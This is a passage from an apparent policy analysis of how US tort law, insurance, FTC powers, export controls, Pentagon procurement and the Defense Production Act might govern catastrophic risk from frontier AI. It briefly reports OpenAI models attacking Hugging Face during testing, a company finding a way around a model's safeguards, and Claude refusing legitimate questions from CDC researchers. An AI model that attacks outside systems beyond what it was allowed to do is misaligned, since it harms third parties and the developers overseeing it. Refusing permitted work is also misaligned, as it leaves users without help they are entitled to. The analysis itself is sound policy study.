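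In the example, the developer's liability falls $900 million short of the expected loss. Suppose the same release also carries a 1 in 100 chance of a smaller accident, in which a customer uses the model to make a toxin and injures several people, causing $10 million of harm. To add $900 million to the developer's expected costs, a court would have to award $90 billion in punitive damages after that accident. The developer would then expect to pay about $1 billion in total, and would buy the filter if it also halved the chance of the toxin accident.

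The punitive award is 9,000 times the actual harm. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would satisfy constitutional due process. A nine-to-one limit would cut the award to $90 million and add less than $1 million to the developer's expected costs. Weil has some support in *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where the Court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages and considered the harm the defendant's scheme could have done. But that scheme was deliberate, and its potential harm was only in the millions of dollars. State law is also an obstacle. California, for instance, allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, which may cover a developer that knowingly ignored its biologists but would not cover an honest mistake.

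*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), a reply to Weil, raises the due-process problem and objects that smaller harms correlated with a catastrophe may be hard to find. It also doubts that the awards, as an indirect and noisy signal, would make developers more careful. The arithmetic supports that doubt. A jury that put the chance of the epidemic at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 would have to award $900 billion, and no jury has the data to tell which estimate is right.

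Developers might also learn to prevent the accidents that lead to awards without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Weil conceded this in a comment under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the proposal. His answer is to base the size of the award on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. A court would add little to the award if an AI office assistant deleted a customer's files, since a developer could fix that without making it any harder to build a pathogen. It would add much more for an accident with a toxin.

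Some catastrophes may happen without smaller accidents first. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil acknowledges that liability handles uninsurable risks badly when such warning shots are unlikely. He adds that liability cannot make a leading company responsible for speeding up its rivals. If one developer's release pushes a competitor to cut its testing short, and the competitor's model causes a disaster, the first developer owes nothing.

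In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability should come first because it directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. He was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who had argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until an agency regulates frontier AI. One advantage of liability is that a court does not need to know in advance which precautions work, as an agency writing rules does, because a developer facing the full cost of harm has a reason to find out. But there is no guarantee that liability will ever make developers pay that full cost.

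Neither position shows that present law is enough. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says he is "highly confident" that current law falls short because it requires proof of negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. He calls his remedies much more controversial than that judgment. Judges could adopt strict liability without a statute, and a state's highest court could loosen some limits on punitive damages, though not the federal constitutional ones. Courts would have to wait for a suitable case, and until then any effect on developers depends on what their lawyers expect courts to do.

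### Insurance

An insurer sets its price before anything goes wrong, so a developer that must buy cover pays for the risk in advance. Weil would require cover that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the notice of his February talk at Harvard College (2026). But no insurer could fully cover the $10 trillion in the example. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* treats about $20 billion, or 0.2 per cent of that sum, as an amount that insurers could mostly or entirely cover.

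Anthropic has made the same point to investors. Its registration statement, which a company files before selling shares to the public, appeared on 26 October 2026. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes its warning that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The company also says it may be unable to get any cover for some AI liabilities. Anthropic was still amending the filing in November. Companies face penalties under securities law for leaving out serious risks, so such warnings tend to be broad, and this one includes no probability estimate.

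The insurance that developers can buy is much smaller. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, relaying the Financial Times, put OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks at about $300 million in 2025 and said the company was considering setting aside investors' money instead. Sellers notes that Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Insurers are also excluding AI from ordinary policies. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Some of the new AI policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which describes every frontier model.

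The table applies each arrangement to the same epidemic and the same toxin accident. The developer would lose in court under every arrangement that includes a liability rule.

| Arrangement | Developer's expected cost |
|---|---|
| Developer could pay the whole $10 trillion | $1 billion |
| Developer can pay $1 trillion | $100 million |
| Developer can pay $250 billion | $25 million |
| Compulsory cover of $20 billion, no other assets | $2 million |
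| Can pay $1 trillion, punitive damages at nine times actual harm | About $101 million |
| Can pay $1 trillion, punitive damages without that limit | About $1 billion |
| Government insures the whole loss and charges the expected cost | $1 billion |

Compulsory private insurance adds little for a company that could already pay $20 billion. It would matter more for a small developer, which might otherwise take more risk because bankruptcy would limit what it had to pay. Insurers could also inspect safeguards and charge more for weak ones, as they do for factories with poor fire protection. Measures that stop a student from starting a small outbreak often prevent large ones too, so an insurer with $20 billion at stake might still insist on useful precautions.

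The last row of the table is the alternative to punitive damages in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. The government would act as insurer of last resort and charge developers a price based on their risk, which would involve less litigation and make it clearer to developers what to fix. The paper concedes that its financial argument fails for human extinction, since no government could pay for that either. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) follows American nuclear law, which caps what operators owe after an accident. It would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic AI incidents, exempt everyone else from liability, and cap what developers owe so that the risk stays insurable. In response to the worry that a cap encourages carelessness, the paper notes that bankruptcy already limits what developers pay.

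Both of these schemes would require legislation. So would a general duty to insure, although a government department could make insurance a term of its contracts with suppliers.

### The FTC's unfairness test

The FTC can sue before anyone is harmed, and it can have an effect without collecting damages. Under the test Congress wrote into the FTC Act in 1994, a practice is unfair if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

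The word "likely" is the biggest obstacle for a case about catastrophe. In ordinary English, a 1 in 10,000 chance is not likely, but the FTC has sometimes read the word more broadly. In 1984 it found that a tractor maker had acted unfairly by failing to warn farmers that hot fuel could spurt from the tank, even though serious accidents were very rare. In its 2016 decision against LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed patient records, it said that a practice may be unfair if the potential injury is large, even if its probability is low. That reading would cover the epidemic. But when LabMD appealed, a federal appeals court put the FTC's order on hold and rejected the idea that a low-probability injury could be "likely". The court's final decision in 2018 went against the FTC on other grounds, so the meaning of the word remains open.

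The injury must also be substantial, which an epidemic clearly is, and must fall on consumers. Most people who caught the virus would never have used the model, but the FTC dealt with a similar problem when it sued makers of phone-tracking apps over harm to people whom the apps' buyers were secretly following. The injury must also be one that consumers could not reasonably avoid, which is true of a virus that somebody else released.

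Whether the benefits outweigh the harm depends on which practice the FTC challenges. If it challenged the sale of the model, the developer could point to billions of dollars of value for customers against an expected loss of $1 billion, and would probably win. The FTC would do better to challenge the sale of the model without the $300 million filter, because then the only benefit to weigh against the expected loss is the money and time the developer saved. The statute also bars the agency from relying mainly on public policy, so a general national interest in preventing biological weapons would not be enough.

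An FTC order must also be specific. In the 2018 decision, the court struck down the FTC's order because it required the laboratory to run a reasonable security programme without identifying any particular act to stop. An order to "test models adequately" would probably fail for the same reason, so the FTC would have to name the tests and need experts to choose them. The FTC would also have to explain why the case differed from Rytr's.

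### Deleting a model

The FTC's harshest remedy for AI is to make a company delete a model. An early data case of this kind was against Everalbum, a photo app that trained facial recognition on its users' pictures. The 2023 settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, is a closer precedent for dangerous models. The agency alleged that Rite Aid used facial recognition to spot shoplifters without taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, such as testing its accuracy first, and that staff wrongly accused customers as a result. Rite Aid agreed to delete the images and the algorithms built from them, and to stop using the technology for surveillance for five years.

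Deletion would remove a frontier model from internal use as well as from sale, so it comes closer to the fourth demand than most consumer remedies. But Rite Aid accepted its order in a settlement, and shoppers had already suffered harm. A frontier developer would have far more reason to fight, and a court would ask why a filter or a restriction on customers would not be enough. Deletion also would not affect copies that other people already hold, and the company could then train a similar model unless the order forbade it.

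### The 2026 inquiry

The FTC is using its consumer protection powers to ask frontier developers about safety. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies that it had opened that summer (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). A senior official told ABC News that the agency was looking into unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

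On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for documents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*). The FTC is focusing on whether the companies took reasonable precautions against models that act without authorisation, including during testing. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic disclosed the investigation in its registration statement, which it filed the same day.

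These demands meet the first of the four, disclosure, and go further than the companion-chatbot study because they concern what models did inside the developers' own test environments. OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because that injury has already happened, the FTC would not have to argue about the word "likely". FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests go on to hack someone, according to The News International. The same reasoning could apply to a much larger cyberattack, but it would help less with a pathogen.

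The investigation may end without a case. At the start of October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*), and the steps reported later that month were all demands for information.

### Liability and developers' testing

If general law already controlled catastrophic risk, developers should be testing more because of it. The clearest change after a lawsuit concerned near-term harm, when OpenAI announced parental controls about a week after the Raine family sued. There is much less evidence that the law has led companies to test more for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI both published frameworks for testing models for biological and cyber dangers in 2023, before Garcia brought the first prominent death suit against a chatbot company. Their lawyers may have had future lawsuits in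 mind, but the companies gave safety as the reason. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) notes that OpenAI also delayed a model over safety concerns in the week that the FTC confirmed its investigation. Several incidents with OpenAI's own agents could explain that delay equally well.

Anthropic's IPO filing suggests that competition discourages safety testing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that added testing could affect its competitive position. CBS News reports that the company also admitted new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them in time. Negligence law counters this pressure only if a developer expects to lose more in court than it would gain by launching first.

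Liability has changed behaviour in other industries, though not always by making products safer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that uncertainty over lawsuits in the 1980s left many businesses, including makers of vaccines and aircraft, unable to afford insurance and sometimes unable to get it at all. It also notes that most injury cases are dismissed or settled, so AI developers have few rulings from which to learn how much testing the law requires.

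Liability can even discourage testing. With the biologists' finding in the virus example, a plaintiff could prove that the developer knew of the danger, and perhaps win punitive damages. If the developer had never run the test, it could still be negligent for failing to look, but the plaintiff would have to prove what a test would have found. The FTC can also require developers to hand over their records, which gives cautious lawyers another reason to advise against writing such findings down.

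## The case that the executive controls frontier models without legal safeguards

Lawsuits and FTC cases take years, and it is unclear whether they can cover a catastrophe. The executive branch has moved much faster. On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump's order on voluntary testing, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the company shut both down. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

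On the third view, officials already decide when the public gets a frontier model, which is the third of the four demands. People who hold this view object that officials use this power in private, on one company at a time and by rules that nobody outside has seen. They doubt that power used this way makes anyone safer.

### De facto licensing

Under de facto licensing, companies wait for government approval although no law requires it. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August 2026, Adam Conner argues from the left that several steps together created such a regime, though no single step did. In his account, the export controls on Anthropic served as a threat to every other developer. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and on 8 July Axios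 reported that the administration had given it the "green light" for a broad launch. In early August officials reportedly finished a framework for reviewing frontier models and declined to publish it. By then, Conner says, the executive was setting the standard, choosing who got early access and approving the release date, without explicit authority from Congress.

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) compares this unfavourably with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He dislikes how the FDA approves drugs, but the agency must at least decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, under a process set by Congress. In Fable's case, another private company had reported a way around the model's safeguards, officials gave Anthropic their evidence verbally, and Anthropic got the controls lifted through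 private talks. Londoño says nobody knows what made the model too dangerous to release, or what would make it safe enough.

In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, the law professors Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) warned in May that without an orderly process, officials would improvise under political pressure when a dangerous model appeared, and would probably overreach. The White House had just cancelled the signing of an earlier draft of the June order, which would have set up a voluntary review of models before release. It cancelled about three hours before the ceremony, after the former White House AI adviser David Sacks phoned the president to object. The president signed a version of the order a week later, but the export controls followed 17 days after the article, and according to Londoño the industry had no reason to expect officials to use that power.

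The argument has two weak points. First, it relies on two episodes in one summer, which is little evidence for a settled regime. Second, Conner and Londoño both describe the export controls as a warning to companies that do not cooperate, but Anthropic says it had tested the model with officials and received assurances that it was safe. If Anthropic is right, developers learned that cooperation would not protect them. They would then have less reason to bring bad test results to the government, and a safety regime depends on those reports.

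### Where the remedies differ

Conner and Londoño agree that the process has no published criteria, no appeal and plenty of room for retaliation. Conner imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model as a "trusted partner" while refusing the Democrats, or holding back one company's model while letting a rival release its own because the president's family has invested in it. He also fears secret demands about what a model may say. Loesel (2026) raised that fear from the right in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. He recounts that China's government began in 2022 by requiring platforms to register their algorithms, and later withheld approval until it was satisfied with a model's ideology.

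They disagree about what to do. Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Londoño also wants a statute, but one limited to significant risks, and he rejects a general requirement for approval before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein would accept the drawbacks of a voluntary review, including delay and the chance that officials use it to favor certain companies, and they look to Congress for stability because the White House cannot provide it. Loesel would add no new power and would leave testing to CAISI, by agreement with the developers.

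Loesel argues that a formal power tempts officials, while Conner argues that it restrains them. The events of June count against Loesel's view. Officials used export law to take Fable off the market while voluntary testing was already under way, so they did not need a new checkpoint. Declining to create a power does little good if officials can do the same thing under older powers with fewer conditions.

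### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The other main evidence for this view concerns the terms on which a developer sells to the military. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out facts that are mostly undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only as written terms, because Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude and could not alter or switch off a model it had handed over.

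In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude before the model could go on its GenAI.mil platform. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal decisions and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

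Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

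Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government's action, according to Conner. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, his under secretary for research and engineering, which complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said they were "very close". Hegseth did not carry out the threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the Act can force a company to supply a model on terms it has rejected.

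### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two procurement statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. They reached opposite results.

| | District court, California | Court of appeals, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A 2010 law on the Pentagon's national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |
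| Must the company have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No, it reacted to the failed contract talks |
| Did Anthropic deserve a hearing first? | Yes, the government had shown no urgency | No, the war with Iran made the matter urgent |

Judge Lin first blocked the government's measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. By August the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic kept secret access to models in military use, which left it arguing that it could not trust the company. Lin found that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic.

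The appeals court deferred much more to the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement during a war, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports. In September it asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and it read unclear parts of the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the 2018 Act required malicious intent, as the older law did.

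On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026)). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)). Michael told CNBC the same day that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). While the ruling stands, contractors may have to report where they use Claude in government work and stop using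 it on Pentagon contracts if told to (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)).

The litigation shows that the third view is wrong in one respect, because legal safeguards do exist when officials issue a formal order. One court used them within three weeks. They are weaker when officials cite national security, as the September ruling shows. They do little against an informal request like the one that delayed GPT-5.6, because a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge.

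### When a safety limit becomes the security risk

The dispute also shows that the government can use its powers to remove a developer's safety limits as well as to impose them. Anthropic had set conditions on how its model could be used, much as a regulator might under the third demand, and the government tried to force it to drop two of them.

The appeals court's reasoning applies beyond autonomous weapons. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory influence it through updates, which is true of every developer. The court also counted past refusals against the company. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, and Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem.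 A filter that stops an anonymous student from getting help with a virus will sometimes stop a government scientist too, so any developer that builds one now has to consider that its refusals may be cited against it in a supply-chain case.

Seventeen former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations argued in a brief of 20 October that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

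The administration has supported some safeguards. Fable came back in the summer with stricter ones after officials objected that the old ones were too weak. The government wanted fewer limits on its own use and more on everybody else's, which makes sense if the danger comes from criminals and foreign states, but less sense for loss of control. A company's judgement that its model is too unreliable to act alone matters especially in military use, and the Pentagon wanted to be able to disregard that judgement for any lawful use.

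### The defence of executive discretion

Defenders of the government can first argue that the executive acts faster than Congress. Mythos became public knowledge in April 2026, and Congress had passed no law on frontier models by December. If testers found on a Monday that a model could break into a power grid's control systems, only the executive could act by Friday.

They can also defend secrecy. An official who explained in detail why Fable was unsafe might have taught others how to get around its safeguards, and attackers would learn from a published threshold which abilities worried the government most. The draft order of May accordingly assigned the National Security Agency to set a classified benchmark for the models the review would cover. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to keep some evidence from the public, but not from judges, who can read classified evidence in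 private, or from congressional committees, which can hear it behind closed doors. Londoño's complaint that officials relied on verbal evidence, with no report from an expert evaluation, would apply equally to a secret process.

Officials describe the arrangements as voluntary, and so does the June order. OpenAI agreed to the limited launch of GPT-5.6, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced it as "bad news", and he knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks before. Whether complying with such a request is voluntary depends on the consequences of refusing. Neither Conner nor Londoño cites a developer that openly refused one, so those consequences are unknown.

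Thayer (2026) makes a narrower argument for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses. The Pentagon told the appeals court that soldiers might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Those are sound reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, which Judge Lin accepted it could do. They do not explain why a contractor should have had to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military, as Hegseth announced in February.

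### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a new coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026, five days after the White House accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. The announcement did not say what authority the group would have, and nothing published by early October gave it a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

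The Super Intelligence Force's known task is to report within 120 days, by early February 2027, on the risks and opportunities of AI and what role the government should play (STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026)). It will also review how agencies learn of AI-related hacks and system failures and recommend better responses, including under powers the agencies already have (Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026)). So the administration has asked officials who hold several non-legislative powers to take stock of what it can do without new legislation.

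The Force has no known powers of its own, but its leaders have considerable powers. Ferguson's agency is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, and Michael wrote the memorandum behind Anthropic's designation. A developer that reports a safety problem to the Force will be reporting it to both men. Trump told the group to keep America in the lead, and Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". He argued that falling behind would leave the country more exposed to its adversaries. Officials who see delay as dangerous may hesitate to hold a model back.

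One sign of a different approach is that Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has cited finance as an example. There, the commission and the Federal Reserve worked out models of risk with the industry. Both agencies act under statutes, publish their rules and have to defend them in court, which is close to what Conner and Londoño are asking for.

### Can a reversible power reduce catastrophic risk?

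Officials can undo an executive decision as quickly as they made it, so the decision reduces risk only if something lasting happens while it is in force.

Suppose a model skilled in virology has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an epidemic each year it is on sale. If officials hold it back for a month and then release it unchanged, they avoid a 1 in 120,000 chance, and they only postpone that risk if the developer still sells the model for the same length of time. If they use the month to get a filter that halves the danger, they avoid a 1 in 20,000 chance every year the filter stays in place. Delay helps more against cyberattacks, because companies with early access can use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their software, and the repairs remain after the government allows general release. No comparable repair protects people from a new virus in a few weeks.

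However, the filter may not stay in place. If officials required it in a private conversation, the public cannot know what was agreed, and courts and later administrations have no rule to enforce. The developer could weaken it, or later officials could ask for its removal, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's limits.

Statutes can be reversed too, but repealing one usually takes a majority in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature. One phone call was enough to stop the signing in May. This difference matters more over time because the danger returns with each new model. If officials make the right decision nine times in ten, they have about a 35 per cent chance of deciding correctly on ten dangerous models in a row. Statutory regulators also make mistakes, but when they have to publish their reasons, scientists and rival companies may notice an error before the model goes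 on sale.

In an emergency, the comparison favours the executive, because a power that can stop a release within a week is valuable even if it lapses a month later. Conner's proposal would keep that speed and add a time limit and oversight by a judge.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell which catastrophes the executive is trying to prevent. The draft order was about cybersecurity, and the public dispute over Fable and Mythos concerned hacking. The framework that officials finished in August may also cover biological weapons, but they have not released it. The developer in the earlier virus example would have no published federal standard for judging whether the government would object to its launch.

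## Whether any existing power can compel testing before release

A published standard would change little unless somebody could also require developers to test their models against it. The 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI is still the best guide to who might have that power. It found that existing law cannot support full licensing of frontier models, but it ranks eleven groups of powers that might achieve part of what licensing would. It deliberately includes some long shots, and it estimates how likely officials are to use each power but not how likely a court is to let them.

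A power to order tests would fall between reporting requirements, which are enough for officials to track models, and licensing, which normally depends on a test result. Congress did not write any of the statutes near the top of the institute's ranking with safety tests for software in mind, so every argument for such a power stretches the law in some way. The laws on biological and chemical weapons, lower in the ranking, are less promising than they first appear. The Federal Select Agent Program, for instance, regulates laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins, but the developer in the virus example holds only a model.

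### The information power in the Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act. He can demand reports, make companies keep records, inspect their premises or property, and take sworn testimony. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Presidents have delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which has mostly used it to survey industries that matter to defence. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Commerce last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. In November 2026, Commerce and the Pentagon announced a more typical survey, which will ask some 500 manufacturers what keeps 3D printing out of defence production, Newsroom America reported.

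President Biden's order of October 2023 relied on this section to require developers to report on their training, security and safety tests. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Developers also had to report who held a model's weights and how it had performed in red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Until the government had written guidance on red-teaming, the reports had to include the results of any such tests the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities or a model's ability to copy itself. Commerce said on social media that it was collecting reports by late January 2024, but it published no details.

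In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reporting routine. A company would have to notify the bureau every quarter if it had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. The same duty would apply to anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second and connected by sufficiently fast networking. At 10^20 operations a second, a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. The bureau estimated that the rule would cover no more than 15 companies. The bureau had not finished the rule when Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

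Critics of the 2023 order argued that the Act "is about production… not restriction". The institute considered that argument legally dubious, and a reporting duty restricts little anyway. The institute gave more weight to the complaint that the reporting had no end date, unlike earlier surveys, which recorded an industry's condition at a single moment. It also noted that President George H. W. Bush objected in 1992 to such surveys in peacetime as an intrusion on business owners. No developer had sued when the institute wrote, and no court ruled on the programme before it ended.

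### Reporting a test and ordering one

The 2023 order's interim rule on dangerous abilities covered only tests that the company had chosen to run. A developer that had never checked whether its model could help someone make a virus could truthfully answer that it had no results. Ball and Frazier nevertheless describe the order as requiring AI model testing.

It is unclear whether Commerce could use section 705 to order a new test. The government's best argument is that its ordinary surveys already make companies produce information they did not have. A factory owner required to say how quickly she could double her output, for example, may have to work that out for the first time. By the same reasoning, a test result is one more fact about a product. The developer would reply that the factory owner is consulting her own records, whereas testing whether a model can help people work with pathogens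 means designing an experiment, recruiting students and virologists to take part, and judging what they produce. A court could reasonably treat that as compelled research.

Another difficulty is that information collected under section 705 has to serve the Act. Ball and Frazier call Title VII, which contains the section, a "potpourri" of provisions that help officials run the Act. They expect the president to struggle to connect compulsory vetting with a specific defence effort or with the state of domestic industry. However, Congress has widened the Act's definition of "national defense" several times. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the Cato Institute, complains that presidents of both parties have used this to subsidise favoured industries. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the committee that coordinates the Act's use has said that the Act's powers over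 contracts and supplies can be used to prevent terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics. An engineered epidemic would surely count as national defence under that guidance, but the testing would still lack a link to supply, since officials learn nothing about shortages by testing what a student can learn from a chatbot. The link is stronger for cyberattacks, because arms makers and their suppliers depend on software that a model might break.

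Officials could instead try to run the test themselves, arguing that a model is property and that running it is a form of inspection. But inspecting a factory means looking at what is already there, and testers would want the developer to switch off the model's refusals first, which would require the developer to build something for the inspector. The Supreme Court also held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant when an owner refuses them entry. A warrant might take only days, but a dispute over whether the statute allows the test would take longer, and section 705 doesn't stop a developer from launching in the meantime.

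A duty to report existing results is still worth having, because the leading companies already do most of the testing. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes in-house programmes at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that run before and after release. In the virus example, the developer's biologists have already made their finding, and a reporting order would require the company to share it with federal officials. But officials would be relying on the companies' methods, including any flaws in them. Business Standard reports that Anthropic argued in November 2026 that tests using a single question may miss how a model behaves over a long conversation. Like lawsuits, a reporting duty also gives developers a reason to avoid tests that might produce awkward results.

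### Ordering the model itself

A different power, in Title I of the Act, lets the president require a company to accept a government contract and fulfil it before other work. The Pentagon appears to have had this power in mind when it threatened in February to make Anthropic supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. In principle, Commerce could place such an order for access to an unreleased model and name CAISI as the customer. But the department's regulations let a supplier refuse an order for something it does not supply, and an unreleased model seems to fit that exception. The exception is weaker for a developer that has already given selected partners early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Even a successful order would only give the government priority over other customers, since a customer has no right to stop the seller from selling to others.

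The president's power to allocate materials would reach further. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that Commerce could in theory reserve scarce AI chips for companies that meet its licensing conditions, which might include tests. It considers this unlikely and describes it as unprecedentedly aggressive. Even during the Covid-19 pandemic, officials used Title I only to speed up supplies such as masks and ventilators. The original Act also let the government requisition property. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, so officials cannot use it to seize a model for testing.

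### Whether the Act is still in force

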